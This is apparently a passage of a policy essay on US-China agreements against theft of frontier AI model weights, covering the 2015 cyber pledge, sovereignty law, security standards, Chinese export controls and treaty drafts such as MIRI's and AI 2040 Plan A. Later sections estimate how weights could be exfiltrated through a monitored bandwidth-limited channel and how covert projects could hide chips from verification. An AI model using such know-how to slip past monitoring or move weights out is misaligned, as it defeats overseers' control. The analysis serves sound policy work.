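The smallest change would be to replace "intellectual property" with "frontier AI models." Each government would then promise not to conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of the other's frontier models with the intent of giving its own companies an advantage, though almost every part of that wording would need more work.

"Conduct" is the easiest part, since it covers theft by a state's own military and intelligence services. But FireEye described China's hackers as a mixture of government units, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and questioned how consistently the state directed them. Much would therefore depend on the phrase "knowingly support," which gives officials a reason not to ask where a useful file came from. CNAS suggested that "knowingly" may have encouraged Beijing to keep its hackers at a greater distance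 so that it could deny involvement.

Negotiators could leave out "knowingly," as the G20 did. That would make a government responsible for helping thieves even when it didn't know what they were doing, and governments may resist a rule that strict. At the 2015 news conference, Obama accepted Xi's point that a leader cannot guarantee the behavior of everyone in the country. He wanted Xi's assurance that the state was not sponsoring the theft and would act when it learned of private hackers.

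The agreement on requests for help offers another solution. If an American developer traced its stolen weights to a server in China, Washington could ask Beijing to seize the copy. A refusal would count against Beijing even if nobody could prove what it had known beforehand. But Washington might have to reveal how it traced the weights, and the thief could make more copies while the two governments exchanged messages.

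A pledge against only "cyber-enabled" theft would be too narrow, because it would miss theft by insiders, which is one of the main routes. It would not cover a bribed employee who walks out with a hard drive, and it might not cover an agent who gets a job at the company and photographs documents. A ban on theft "by any means" would cover these cases, but it would also restrict the recruitment of human spies, which the 2015 pledge did not restrict.

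The phrase "cyber-enabled theft" could also be too broad, because American officials could argue that it covers distillation through false accounts, and Beijing would disagree. Leaders who wanted a quick announcement might welcome the ambiguity, but the two governments would probably soon accuse each other of bad faith. A pledge that covered only the copying of weights would avoid this problem.

The 2015 phrase "confidential business information" covers a model that a company keeps on its own servers, but it might not cover one that a government built for itself or a commercial model that an army had retrained on secret data. Those could be the models a rival most wants. A pledge that named frontier weights directly would cover them regardless of who owned them, but it would also require each government to give up stealing the other's military models, which both would be reluctant to do.

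The clause on commercial intent is the most serious problem. It made the 2015 agreement possible by leaving both countries free to spy for national security, but that exception was also a large loophole. Many new technologies have both civilian and military uses, and Burke suggested that Chinese leaders may have seen stealing such technology as a matter of security, which the promise did not cover. The Trump administration widened the loophole by treating economic security as part of national security.

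A frontier model has far more uses than navigation software. The same weights can write a company's advertisements and search a foreign military network for weaknesses. Outsiders could not tell from the theft alone which use the thief intended, and a government could honestly say it wanted both. A government that stole a model to use it for hacking, the motive Lohn saw emerging in China, would not be breaking a promise based on the 2015 sentence.

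American policy also makes the clause harder to rely on. The Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of advanced models on national security grounds (Kurosaki, 2026, *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*), though the rule was gone by May 2025. If the US government says that a model is vital to national security, it can't easily argue that a rival could only have wanted it for commercial reasons.

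A workable pledge would therefore have to define the banned act by what was taken, regardless of motive. It might read: "Neither government will copy or acquire the weights of the other country's frontier models without permission, or help anyone else to do so, by any means or for any purpose." A second sentence could require each government to investigate credible reports of stolen weights on its territory.

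A ban on copying weights for any purpose would restrict the United States more than the 2015 pledge did. Obama said in 2015 that the American government did not hack for commercial gain, so by his account the country was giving up nothing. The broader ban would cover work the NSA might want to do. If a Chinese company built a model unusually good at breaking into American networks, American intelligence would have a strong reason to want a copy to study. Negotiators could still permit spying to learn what a model can do. But a spy with enough access to test a model secretly may also be able to copy it, so the other side would struggle to tell which had happened.

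Compliance would also be harder to measure. FireEye could estimate a trend because the hackers had attacked many companies over several years, but only a few companies build frontier models. Even if attempts on those companies fell by 90 percent, one successful theft could defeat the pledge's main purpose, and the victim might never find out.

Washington could try to repeat the pressure that produced the 2015 pledge. It has already threatened sanctions over distillation, and a summit again gives both leaders a reason to want an announcement. But Chinese technology companies already face American tariffs and export controls, so Beijing has less to lose from further penalties than it did then. Washington would probably have to offer Beijing something as well as threaten it.

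### A norm that starts with allies

Maldonado's one-paragraph proposal for the Center for Data Innovation would not need China's consent. Maldonado calls for "common norms against state-backed AI model theft" among countries with leading AI industries, naming the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and France. Maldonado argues that because distillation works through online services and can pass through almost any country, joint action would reach further than American sanctions and make theft more expensive. Maldonado does not say what the norm would forbid, who would decide that a state had broken it, or how members would respond. "Model theft" could include stealing weights, but the argument concerns only distillation.

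A norm on distillation could do some good without China's participation, because its members would do much of the work. If Britain and Japan required resellers of AI services to verify their customers' identities, Chinese developers would have fewer ways to buy access through those countries. Members could also share evidence about suspicious accounts and refuse to do business with companies that relied on those accounts.

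Governments could also make accusations jointly. In February 2018, seven governments jointly blamed Russia for the NotPetya cyberattack. Segal and Laskai wanted the United States to respond to Chinese commercial hacking in the same way, followed by sanctions. They thought a broad coalition would make the dispute look less like a quarrel between two rivals and more like China's refusal to accept a widely shared rule.

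A norm among allies would do less to stop the theft of weights. An intelligence service that breaks into a developer's network doesn't need an account with a reseller, so the members could only raise the penalty if they caught it. Russia's example does not suggest that shared blame deters much. American and British authorities say Russia's foreign intelligence service carried out the SolarWinds intrusion, an espionage campaign discovered in 2020, after allies had publicly blamed Russia for the NotPetya attack. The comparison is imperfect, because NotPetya destroyed data while SolarWinds was mainly spying, which the allies had not asked Russia to give up. But it shows that public blame for one kind of cyber operation did not make Russia more cautious about another.

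The history of the 2015 pledge also supports starting with China. Burke noted that, by some estimates, China carried out more than half of the world's state-sponsored economic espionage, so a pledge without China would have left out the largest source. The Obama administration therefore approached Beijing first and the G20 afterward. The G20 statement also carried more weight because it included rivals as well as like-minded countries.

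Maldonado would reverse the order, starting with allies and perhaps adding China later. The allies could at least agree on a definition and have a text ready if Beijing became willing to negotiate. But Beijing would have had no part in writing it, and might see it as another attempt to keep Chinese companies away from Western technology. Kimmel reported that Chinese state media had already accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

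The allies would be more convincing if they accepted the same limits. They could promise not to steal frontier models from each other, which would require them to give up fairly little, or promise not to steal them from anyone. A rule that forbade China to steal an American model but allowed the allies to steal a Chinese one would work as a mutual defense arrangement, and China would have little reason to treat it as a norm.

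Allies already have a partial framework for cooperation. The State Department launched the Pax Silica initiative in December 2025, and by July 2026 its declaration had 24 signatories, including Britain, Japan and Australia. They committed to protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control," as quoted by Kurosaki. This commitment leaves open whether a foreign government that steals such technology has broken international law.

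### Why states that hack abroad avoid broad rules

The allies could close that gap by declaring that any unauthorized entry into another country's computers is illegal. Many have avoided doing so because the rule would apply to their own intelligence services. The legal dispute is over whether a foreign government violates a state's sovereignty, its authority over its own territory, simply by getting into a computer there. Kurosaki, a professor of international law, sorts states into three groups.

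| Position | Who holds it | When an intrusion is illegal | Does copying weights count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorized access violates sovereignty | France and the African Union, among others | As soon as a foreign state gets in | Yes |
| Only certain effects violate sovereignty | Most Western states, and Japan | When it causes damage or loss of function, or interferes with essential government work | Usually no, because the original keeps working |
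| No commitment to a separate sovereignty rule | Britain and the United States, in different ways | In Britain's view, when it coerces another state; the United States leaves the question open | No in Britain's view; unclear in the American one |

These positions largely follow each state's interests. The African Union's 55 members have mostly been targets of hacking, so a broad rule would protect them while requiring them to give up little. Britain and the United States have agencies that secretly enter foreign networks, and a broad rule would make much of that work illegal. Japan also relies on some freedom to act, because its new cyberdefense system allows it to enter and disable an attacker's computers.

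The theft of American personnel records in 2015 shows how far Washington was prepared to accept the consequences. Hackers took the Office of Personnel Management's background-check files on more than 21 million people, and American officials suspected China. A former director of both the CIA and the NSA called the theft "honorable espionage work." Kurosaki argues that this attitude is harder to maintain when the target is a model, because the thief gets the capability itself as well as information about it.

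If a state's theft of a model violates international law, the victim state may respond with countermeasures, which are proportionate acts that would normally be illegal. If the theft is not a violation, the victim is mostly limited to unfriendly but lawful steps, such as sanctions and expelling diplomats. Allies can take those steps together, but they have no shared legal basis for going further.

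Kurosaki believes the law is moving toward the broad rule, and AI may speed this up by giving the United States and Britain more to protect. This is plausible, but neither country has adopted the rule so far. The United States has even opposed a dedicated group on international law within the UN's new forum on cybersecurity.

Accepting a broad rule would not guarantee good behavior either. China has championed "cyber sovereignty" since 2015, yet many governments regard it as one of the most active intruders into foreign networks. Kurosaki responds that a state weakens a rule when it claims a right to break it, but not when it breaks the rule and denies doing so. The law may therefore survive a theft, but that would not recover the stolen model.

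A narrow no-theft commitment would let a government promise to leave frontier weights alone without accepting that all its other intrusions were illegal. This would matter even among the allies Maldonado names, since France treats any unauthorized access as a violation of sovereignty, Japan looks at the effects, and Britain does not accept that a separate sovereignty rule exists. They would struggle to agree on a general legal rule, but could more easily sign a political statement that named frontier weights and left the wider dispute open. Such a statement would not give them a new right to take countermeasures. If it applied to everyone's models, Britain would still have to tell its intelligence services not to copy Chinese ones.

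## Agreements to guard models instead of promises not to take them

A government could promise to guard its own models instead of promising not to steal a rival's. The United States and China would each make their developers protect model weights from criminals and terrorists, but neither country would have to stop spying on the other. This would help against thieves who haven't signed any agreement, since a promise not to steal can't restrain them.

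Rival countries have a reason to want each other to guard their models, because the damage from a stolen model can cross borders. If criminals stole a model from a company in San Francisco and used it to attack hospitals in Shanghai, the company would suffer little of the harm, so it has too little reason to pay for the strongest defenses. A duty to guard models is also easier to check than a promise not to steal them, because a government can show visitors how it protects a data center but can't show them that its spies aren't stealing models.

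### Nonproliferation in "Superintelligence Strategy"

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents a prominent version of the idea. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect the superpowers to restrain each other mainly by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. They want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small rogue states altogether, because these are less predictable. They call this nonproliferation, after the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

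Governments would track advanced AI chips through export licenses and inspections, and the chips could shut down after crossing a forbidden border. Developers would secure their weights and research ideas and build safeguards into the models they offer to the public, for example by checking a customer's identity before helping with research on viruses.

The claim that rivals share an interest in guarding models rests on nuclear history. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped secure Russian uranium and chemical weapons through the Nunn–Lugar program, because unsecured material threatened Americans too. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly suggest urging China to keep track of its AI chips. They don't explicitly make the same proposal for model weights, but they argue that every state wants to limit what terrorists can do with AI, and they call for agreements to stop high-risk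 models from spreading.

The precedent is imperfect because Russia in the 1990s was short of money and accepted American help, while China can pay for its own security. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as a pact to keep nuclear material from terrorists, but its main purpose was to stop more states from building nuclear weapons.

They would defend weights against "well-resourced terrorist organizations and ideological insider threats," which is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, but would not try to keep the superpowers out. They argue that stopping the most capable states would take years of extreme effort and drive much of the talent out of American companies. Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most of these companies, and many other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance. The measures they recommend are fairly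 modest, such as multi-factor login, better vetting, and closing the blinds during internal presentations. A company could also announce, truthfully or not, that its weights contain hidden back doors, to make a thief afraid to use them.

A state could do all this and still steal its rival's models. But each theft creates another copy that someone has to guard, and intelligence agencies also have security failures. In 2017, the hackers behind the WannaCry attack used a tool that had leaked from the NSA to infect computers in about 150 countries. A government that had secretly copied a rival's model could hardly let inspectors check how well it was guarding the copy. The danger from terrorists is therefore a reason for states to commit to not stealing models, as well as to improve security.

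### What rivals could share

Two governments that agreed to guard their models could also help each other do it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers whether cooperation in each of four areas of technical work would make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm.

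| Area | Example | A main concern | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors could learn about a data center's hardware and security, or a partner could hide a back door in the tools | Easier |
| Protocols | Agreeing on safety procedures and definitions | States could bend the standards to favor their own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Building shared software or computing facilities for safety research | Developers could reuse them to build stronger models | Harder |
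| Evaluations | Testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons | The tests could reveal secret national security information | Harder |

These are the researchers' own judgments, not the results of an experiment, and they did not rule out cooperation in the harder areas.

Bucknall and colleagues include standards for securing weights among the protocols. Each company would keep its own defenses secret, but the two countries could work together on the underlying methods. They could study encryption for very large models, agree on how security hardware should connect to AI systems, and develop ways for an outsider to confirm that a developer's protections work without seeing the weights. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to international encryption standards, which countries developed together while each kept its own secure systems.

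Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the NSA had promoted an international standard for generating random numbers for encryption, and that the standard contained a weakness the NSA could exploit. China and the United States would both have to worry about a similar weakness in a standard for protecting weights. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for verification tools, which is to develop them publicly and pay outsiders to find flaws.

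Incident warnings would need less technical cooperation. The two governments would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident and who should be told what. They could send warnings through the communications channel for incidents involving advanced AI that they set up in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If criminals stole an American model that was good at hacking, a prompt warning would give Chinese banks and power companies time to prepare. But the victim would have to admit the theft, and the details could reveal how it detects intruders. A warning would also do little good if the rival government's own spies had stolen the model.

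The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted also valued several of these measures. They ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance, after deterrence. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights while a model is running, came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. However, they had in mind cooperation between companies and their own governments, and perhaps few wanted to help a foreign state they were also trying to deter.

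### The comparison with nuclear locks

The usual precedent for helping a rival with security is the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. The United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides gained from preventing an accidental war, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

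RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws cautious advice from the comparison. Earlier contact between American and Soviet experts helped make the exchange possible. A lack of such contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favor sharing. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them, which could increase the danger. AI safety methods could have the same effect, because better "seatbelts and brakes" let a driver go faster. RAND therefore favored starting contact early but keeping to subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. China already had practical experience with incident reporting because all three of its AI regulations required some form of it.

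That advice concerned AI safety in general. The comparison has another weakness when applied to the security of weights. The United States gained nothing if a rogue Soviet officer could set off a warhead, so it lost little by giving away the lock. But it may gain a great deal if its spies can copy a Chinese model. Advice that helped a Chinese developer keep out criminals could also make it harder for the NSA to copy the developer's models, and helping an American developer could hinder China's spies in the same way.

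A government could try to limit the harm to its own spying by sharing only advice that stops weaker attackers. Advice that brought a developer up to SL3 would stop most criminals, while a top intelligence agency might still get in. This matches the level of defense that Hendrycks and colleagues want. But the approach depends on criminals remaining much less capable than spies. As AI models get better at hacking, criminals could use them to attempt break-ins that once required a state's resources. Developers would then need stronger defenses just to stop criminals, and sharing advice on those defenses would hinder the government's own spies more.

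A no-theft commitment would reduce this conflict of interest if both governments kept it, because they would then lose little by helping each other secure their models. If they only pretended to stop copying each other's weights, each would still have a reason to give bad security advice and to distrust the advice it received.

Distrust is already a problem. According to MacCarthy, Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that would let the United States watch what they do. Beijing is therefore unlikely to put American security hardware around its best models. Accusations of theft can also end cooperation on security. American and Chinese nuclear scientists worked together on protecting nuclear materials in the 1990s, but the exchanges ended in 1999, in the uproar over a congressional report that accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

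### Models that anyone can download

Even perfect security against theft would not help if the developer published the weights. A terrorist group with enough computers could download the model and remove its safeguards, as it could with a stolen copy. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a model can help build weapons of mass destruction, publishing its weights may be far more dangerous than letting a rival superpower steal them, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use the model to make a biological weapon.

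The problem affects China most directly, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper reported in The Wire China in June 2026 that Chinese companies had made 41 percent of the models downloaded from Hugging Face, the main Western site for open models. That figure measures popularity rather than danger, but they also wrote that open-weight models had consistently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. An agreement that secured only closed models might therefore keep a given ability from terrorists for less than a year.

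A duty to guard models would close this gap only if it also limited what developers may publish. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They compare it to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons. Governments would have to agree on how to test for that level of skill, and they would have to test before release, because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it.

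Loke and Casper would start with a working group of American and Chinese experts, which could develop shared standards for high-risk open-weight models. They see open models as a promising subject because researchers in either country can inspect the published weights without trusting the other government or entering its data centers. This is an advantage over closed models, but an inspection after release could prove that a developer had broken the standard only when the weights were already widely available.

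Both governments would find strict limits on open models hard to accept. American policy endorses open models as a source of innovation. Beijing has made them part of its industrial strategy and values them as a way to reduce the effect of American chip controls. A ban covering only open models with the few most dangerous abilities would interfere least with these aims. It would still restrict China more than the United States, whose strongest models are already closed.

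### What China now has to protect

China's reliance on open weights is also the main reason to think that only the United States would gain from a no-theft commitment. But during 2026, Beijing began to treat China's strongest models more like assets to keep inside the country.

In July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. They also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology under China's national security law, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Three unnamed people identified the attendees, according to China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026). According to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba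 and ByteDance AI Models* (2026), the ideas covered both open and closed models but might apply only to future ones, and Beijing might never adopt them.

MacCarthy went further that month, writing that China was moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users. He wrote that Chinese leaders feared the United States could use the models to attack Chinese networks. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thought Beijing had not yet decided, and later events fit this view better. Xi had called for both "open source and openness" and "security and controllability" in a July speech, and Chinese companies were still publishing their weights at the time.

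On October 16, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) invited comments until November 15 and required companies to register certain transfers abroad immediately. Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, an article for a Chinese magazine, described the proposed limits on large models. The core technology of a model would need permission for export if the model met any one of these conditions:

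- Its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, a count that includes its weights.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The draft would ban exports of some technology outright, including models trained on the most sensitive national data and high-performing AI agents built for defense, core government work or critical infrastructure.

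Published models are exempt. Rong points out that the controls would apply to Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is closed and over the size limit. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are also over the limit, but their open versions would be exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would count as a top-ten model, but it would also be exempt because DeepSeek has already published the weights.

Beijing also promised a nearly automatic license for companies that want to publish a new model. On October 22, an account linked to Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). So the draft does not prevent Chinese companies from releasing models openly, but it gives officials a chance to block a release. Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*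 (2026) that Beijing was making this power clear.

The ministry's stated reasons for the controls resemble the argument for a shared duty to guard models. Its spokesperson said that tools for writing malicious code could endanger China and humanity if non-state groups obtained them, according to the state news agency Xinhua (Xie and Huang, 2026, *Commerce Ministry Explains Revisions to the Export Catalog*). According to The Wire China, American media had reported that misuse of open-source tools by such groups was on the agenda for the May summit between Trump and Xi. The spokesperson also offered to work with other countries against the spread of AI technology and the loss of control over it. The offer is vague, and the controls alone do not make developers improve their defenses.

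They are aimed mainly at legal transfers. Rong traces them partly to the AI company Manus, which moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing then ordered the parties to cancel the deal. Export rules can stop a sale like that, and a tougher law could punish a Chinese employee who leaked a model. Neither would restrain the NSA, a threat that a no-theft commitment would address, at least in principle.

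The draft might also help negotiators define what the commitment protects. Like the Biden administration's short-lived export rule on model weights, it uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and exempts published models. Because two rivals writing rules for their own purposes chose similar criteria, a pledge could apply to unpublished weights above that threshold.

China would therefore gain from an agreement too. It has closed models and government systems to protect, and even a company that publishes its models has something to lose if they are stolen before release. But the United States would probably still gain more. AsiaOne reported that Anthropic and OpenAI remained ahead, with help from American chip controls. Whoever is behind has more to gain from stealing models, so an agreement against theft would favor the leader. The difference in benefits would shrink if China kept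 more of its best models closed.

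## Theft provisions inside agreements to limit AI development

Some proposals would have the United States and China limit AI development by capping the computing power used to train a model or by halting the most advanced training. Theft would matter more under such an agreement than it does today, because a state that copied a rival's model would have one it had promised not to train itself. The main proposals are built around monitored chips and guarded data centers rather than a promise not to steal, and one of them would publish most of the research methods that spies now seek.

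### Why a cap makes a stolen model more valuable

Agreements to limit AI development rely mainly on monitoring chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, enough for inspectors to find and monitor, but running a finished model takes far fewer.

Chips that would take years to train an advanced model can run a stolen copy immediately. A draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, the most that the draft normally allows for training a model. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations,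 so the same chips would need about eight years to train it, but they can run it now. DeepSeek published R1's weights, but a stolen copy of a closed model of similar size would be just as easy to run.

A thief could also improve the copy by training it further. The draft limits further training of older models to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which 16 unmonitored chips could perform in about ten weeks.

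A cap also makes research methods more valuable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone provided about two years of such progress. A covert project with few chips would depend heavily on advances like these.

The damage from one theft depends on whether lawful development continues. If it has stopped, a covert project can steal the best existing model, train it further and move ahead of its rivals. If lawful models keep improving, the stolen copy soon goes out of date, but each new model gives spies another target.

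### The MIRI draft and its annotated twin

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders believe that AI far smarter than people would cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, would stop progress toward such systems, possibly for decades. It bans training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve any training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The two countries would run it through a council on which each has a veto.

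The articles on training, chips, research and inspections do not forbid governments from stealing another country's models. The draft also lets owners of monitored chips keep running existing models, and the monitors mainly check whether the chips are training new ones. A Chinese company could therefore run a stolen American model in a declared data center without exceeding any limit on training.

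A similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. None of its fifteen articles expressly bans theft. The closest is a rule on safety tests, under which governments "will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the owner agrees. That rule limits what a government can learn from the treaty's own tests and does not mention spying.

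MIRI's draft also bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training site, which is meant to prevent them from stealing models. But a developer must give the agreement's technical body a copy of a model in training if the body asks for one, and the body may not withhold information relevant to compliance from the US or Chinese government. It is therefore unclear whether one government could legally obtain the weights of the other's model. The loss would probably be small, since the rules apply to fairly weak models trained with approved methods.

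The draft clearly permits spying to detect violations. Each party would use "National Technical Means," an arms-control term for a country's own monitoring, which the draft defines to include satellites, intercepted signals and cyber operations. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort centered on its intelligence agencies. Neither would be allowed to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide activities from it.

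Cold War treaties such as SALT I, the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on missiles, contain similar rules. Those treaties relied largely on satellites, which could not steal the missiles they photographed, whereas a hacker inside an AI developer's network might steal the weights. The draft protects only spying for verification, but a government caught near the weights could say it was looking for a secret training run. The ban on interference also leaves it unclear whether the developer may remove the intruder.

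The draft says that this monitoring must follow international law, but governments disagree about whether international law prohibits hacking into a foreign computer. A more direct solution would be to add a sentence saying that verification never justifies copying weights. This would extend to spies the rule that already applies to inspectors. It would still be hard to enforce, but governments could no longer cite verification as an excuse for copying weights.

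The draft also voids any confidentiality agreement that would stop an employee from reporting a violation, and it offers whistleblowers asylum. An engineer could use this protection to expose a secret project. A government could also abuse it by encouraging an engineer to leave with valuable files and calling the files evidence, although the protection covers only reports made in good faith.

The draft deals with research secrets mainly by stopping people from creating new ones. It restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and it forbids governments to conduct, share or procure the research it bans outright. A state that stole a banned method and developed it further would break the agreement even without a rule on theft. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organizations.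 Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these checks could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead in AI. They accept both because they consider a race to superintelligence much worse.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder treaty that would let development continue, with strict oversight of any model above a set threshold of computing power. Auditors would examine each developer's models, management and information security, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The security audits would enforce a duty to protect models from theft, but would not enforce a commitment to refrain from stealing them.

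### What Plan A would publish

*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, takes a different approach to research secrets. It describes what the project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to monitor nearly all AI chips and slow development, which delays superintelligence until 2040. Lawful models keep improving up to a capability limit that both governments raise together, until they pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as top human experts.

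The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement, compares four ways of handling research secrets under such a deal and estimates how much progress in methods would leak under three of them.

| Option | What happens to research methods | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Developers make nearly all code, experiments and documentation public | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Auditors from both countries see the research; edited reports may leave the site, and researchers come and go | About 47% |
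| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors stay on site and cannot send information out | About 14% |
| Shut it all down | Governments ban large-scale AI research | No estimate |

The authors call these estimates very rough and say that they are not security experts. They doubt that anyone can keep methods secret. By their estimate, almost half would leak even if developers worked behind a guarded perimeter, because researchers can memorize ideas and take them home. Only confining the researchers would reduce that share to 14 percent, and few people would accept those working conditions.

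The paper recommends total research transparency. It acknowledges that this would help covert projects, but treats bad regulation as the greater danger. If methods were public, outside experts could find flaws in a developer's safety claims, and officials would not have to rely on employees of the companies they regulate. Companies would also have less reason to race for a better method, since their competitors would see it immediately. The two governments would slow the discovery of new methods to limit what covert projects could learn.

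Publishing research methods would largely replace a ban on stealing them. A government has little reason to bribe an engineer for code it can download, and nobody would have to prove where a rival learned a technique. But publication also gives the methods to criminals and small states outside the agreement.

### What Plan A would keep secret

Plan A would not publish weights. The transparency plan calls for security strong enough to keep out hostile states, because leaked weights would "greatly accelerate covert projects" and make misuse more likely. The plan does not treat a leak as necessarily fatal, but it anticipates that this level of security will become necessary once AI matches top human experts.

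Each research data center would keep its weights, along with some training data and settings, in a closed database whose contents no person could view. Code and records of the AI's reasoning would go into a second database, from which anyone could request information. All outgoing information would pass through a channel limited to about one megabyte per second, and the public would get a copy of everything sent.

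The speed limit would protect the weights only if monitors also noticed unusual traffic. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says that stealing them over the network would take decades. (The blog's author, Scott Alexander, wrote some of the scenario.) But at one megabyte per second, a thief using the whole channel could copy a five-terabyte model in about two months. The claim of decades is more plausible if the thief has to hide the weights inside ordinary traffic. At 1 percent of the channel's capacity, the theft would take about 16 years.

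Weights would also travel over a much faster link to separate data centers that serve customers. Those sites would run only approved models and release only their verified answers. This would make it harder to copy the weights, but a covert project could still try to distill a model from the answers it received through ordinary accounts. As a partial safeguard, the models released to the public in the scenario are deliberately bad at AI research.

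Critics of total transparency have focused on the published methods. A reader commenting on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI 2040* objected that people could use new techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerously capable. This is a serious gap because governments can't recall those models or a published technique, and slowing the discovery of new methods would narrow the gap but not close it.

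Another reader, responding to the AI Futures Project's announcement, wanted governments to restrict AI research to people with security clearances and make it a serious crime to spread the results. American and Chinese officials would work inside each other's laboratories. A third participant replied that both governments would then know any powerful new method, and each could use it without the other finding out. One of the scenario's writers added that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge risks, but was open to the idea if political support appeared. A ban on theft would not stop each government from learning the other's methods if its inspectors could see everything.

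Independent audits would be a compromise. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, wrote that audits could achieve a great deal but would leave the public less able to trust the results. Audits would also keep methods private, so spies would still have something to steal.

### How far a covert project could get

Plan A assumes that each country will cheat as much as it can. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, leaving 1.5 percent for covert projects. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo, similarly write that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare.

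Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world total at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s. 1.5 percent of that would be about 300,000, though the total will be larger by the time any deal begins. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s, so the owner would have to spread 300,000 across more than 30 smaller sites to hide them.

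Plan A treats this as tolerable because lawful developers would have more than 60 times as much computing power. It calculates that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The same chips would be a much greater threat to MIRI's halt. Working together at the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, 300,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about an hour. Scher and colleagues also say that the number of hidden chips matters, rather than their share of the total.

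The estimate of more than a decade applies to a project that trains its own AI. A project that stole the latest weights could start at the frontier and use its chips to run many copies, including some that worked on developing better AI. It would fall behind as lawful models improved, unless it kept stealing or the copies made progress quickly. Plan A therefore needs strong protection for weights, even though it gives up on protecting methods.

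A stolen or published method could also shorten the decade. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* asked what would happen if a covert project developed a brainlike design that needed far less computing power. The reply was that such leaps have been rare, and that Plan A would not obviously make them more common. That forecast is reasonable, but a single such leap could undermine the deal.

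### Objections to Plan A and the authors' replies

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is only half a deal, because it explains how the US and China would watch and threaten each other but not how they would settle disagreements. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job. American regulators think the method is dangerous, but their Chinese counterparts disagree. The two presidents argue and threaten each other by phone until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both sides.

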